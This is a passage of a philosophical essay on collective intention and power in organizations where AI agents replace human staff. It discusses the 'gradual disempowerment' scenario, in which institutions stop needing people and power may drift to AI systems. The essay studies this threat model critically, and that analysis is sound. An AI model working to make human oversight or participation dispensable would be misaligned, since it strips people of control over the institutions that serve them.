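The argument about power has the same difficulty. "The power lies with the human participants" could mean either that they hold it together or that each of them holds some. "We intend to visit the Taj Mahal" is ambiguous in the same way. If they hold the power together, something has to unite them. Ana and Ben are united by more than being human, since they talk to each other, make plans and would each notice if the other stopped turning up. In their case the lawyers could insist that they share an intention to get the claims settled, with Clerk's help. This is enough for the argument, which requires a collective intention but not a group agent.

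In a larger organization, the people may have no such connection. An insurer might have forty human employees scattered among several thousand AI agents, with each person dealing only with the agents nearby. The forty may never have heard of one another. They don't meet Bratman's conditions, because their intentions don't depend on each other, and they have never openly committed themselves to anything together. Much like left-handed people, they share a characteristic but have no collective intention.

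The lawyers could then fall back on the other reading, that each person holds some of the power. But the shares people hold may not add up to the whole power. Suppose that opening a bank's vault takes two keys, each held by a different employee, and that the bank replaces one of the employees with a machine. If the machine turns its key whenever the remaining employee turns hers, she can now open the vault alone. If it turns its key only after assessing the request itself, she can't open the vault alone, and the power to open it doesn't lie with her, even if the machine has no mind and isn't party to anything.

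The bank's managers, who installed the machine, arguably hold the power as long as they really could remove it. But this changes the argument, because their power would come from controlling the machine and not from taking part in a collective intention. People in a mixed organization hold its power to the extent that they control its AI systems, and showing that those systems aren't participants doesn't show that anyone controls them.

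Storrs-Fox thinks the position of the people in the organization also matters to blame. In his view, an agent is culpable for an action only if it could apply some grasp of morality to that action, and a mixed group can do this only if humans play a suitable role in bringing the action about. If they don't, the group may do serious harm without being culpable for it. List, who addresses the same risk, thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can function as moral agents or arrangements are in place to transfer liability for what they do.

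### Institutions that stop needing people

In the insurer's case, the directors, customers and courts are still human, even when nobody is left in the claims team. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems displaced people from most roles in the economy, culture and government. They argue that institutions now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without people's work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen what happens without it.

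The nearest example they give is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil. Because it doesn't need its citizens' taxes, it has less reason to listen to them. A government that could raise its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to avoid antagonizing them too much. If AI systems took over their work, the dictator would no longer have to worry about that.

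None of this requires an AI system to seize power. Companies might adopt AI agents because their competitors had, and those that kept strict human oversight might lose business. The vending-machine company's results are a small example of this pressure, since letting its workers freely overrule the system reduced its sales. Kulveit and colleagues also think that every AI system could do what its operators asked while the institutions as a whole drifted away from what people want.

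*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters more for a claim about all of society than for one about a single organization. An organization can become dependent on an AI system that never improves, because the people who knew how to do the work have left. But its customers can still take their business elsewhere, and they can vote for a government that regulates insurers. Kulveit and colleagues must therefore also claim that these outside checks would weaken as people lost their income and their usefulness to the state.

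Searle's account explains well why people would lose some of their power over a ruler who had an army of obedient machines. On his view even a dictator depends on acceptance, but this ruler would need far fewer people to go along. By Searle's standards, the ruler would be like an occupying army, with plenty of power but no authority over anyone who hadn't accepted the regime.

Searle's account does less well if there is no such ruler, because it doesn't allow for power passing to the AI systems themselves. If institutions drifted out of everyone's control, he would have to say that people had lost power and nobody had gained it. That may be accurate in some cases. But Kulveit and colleagues also think people could in effect hand a great deal of power to AI systems, and Searle would have to treat this as a figure of speech.

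Gilbert's account could explain why people might keep complying with their government for a long time, since a joint commitment to accept its decisions would outlast their private faith in it. But in the scenario, the government no longer needs people to comply, so their obligations to one another would remain but make very little difference to what it did.

Bratman's account fits the later stages best. Once an institution no longer depended on human participation, nearly everyone might be in the penumbra of its rules, following them because that made life easier. The AI agents running it could form the kernel that upholds the rules if they had policies of their own, treated the rules as standards and corrected one another's departures from them. On his account, the institution would then have real collective intentions that belonged to no human being. If the agents had no such policies,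 the rules would be like the one that keeps everyone in the office until seven, which persists even though nobody wants it.
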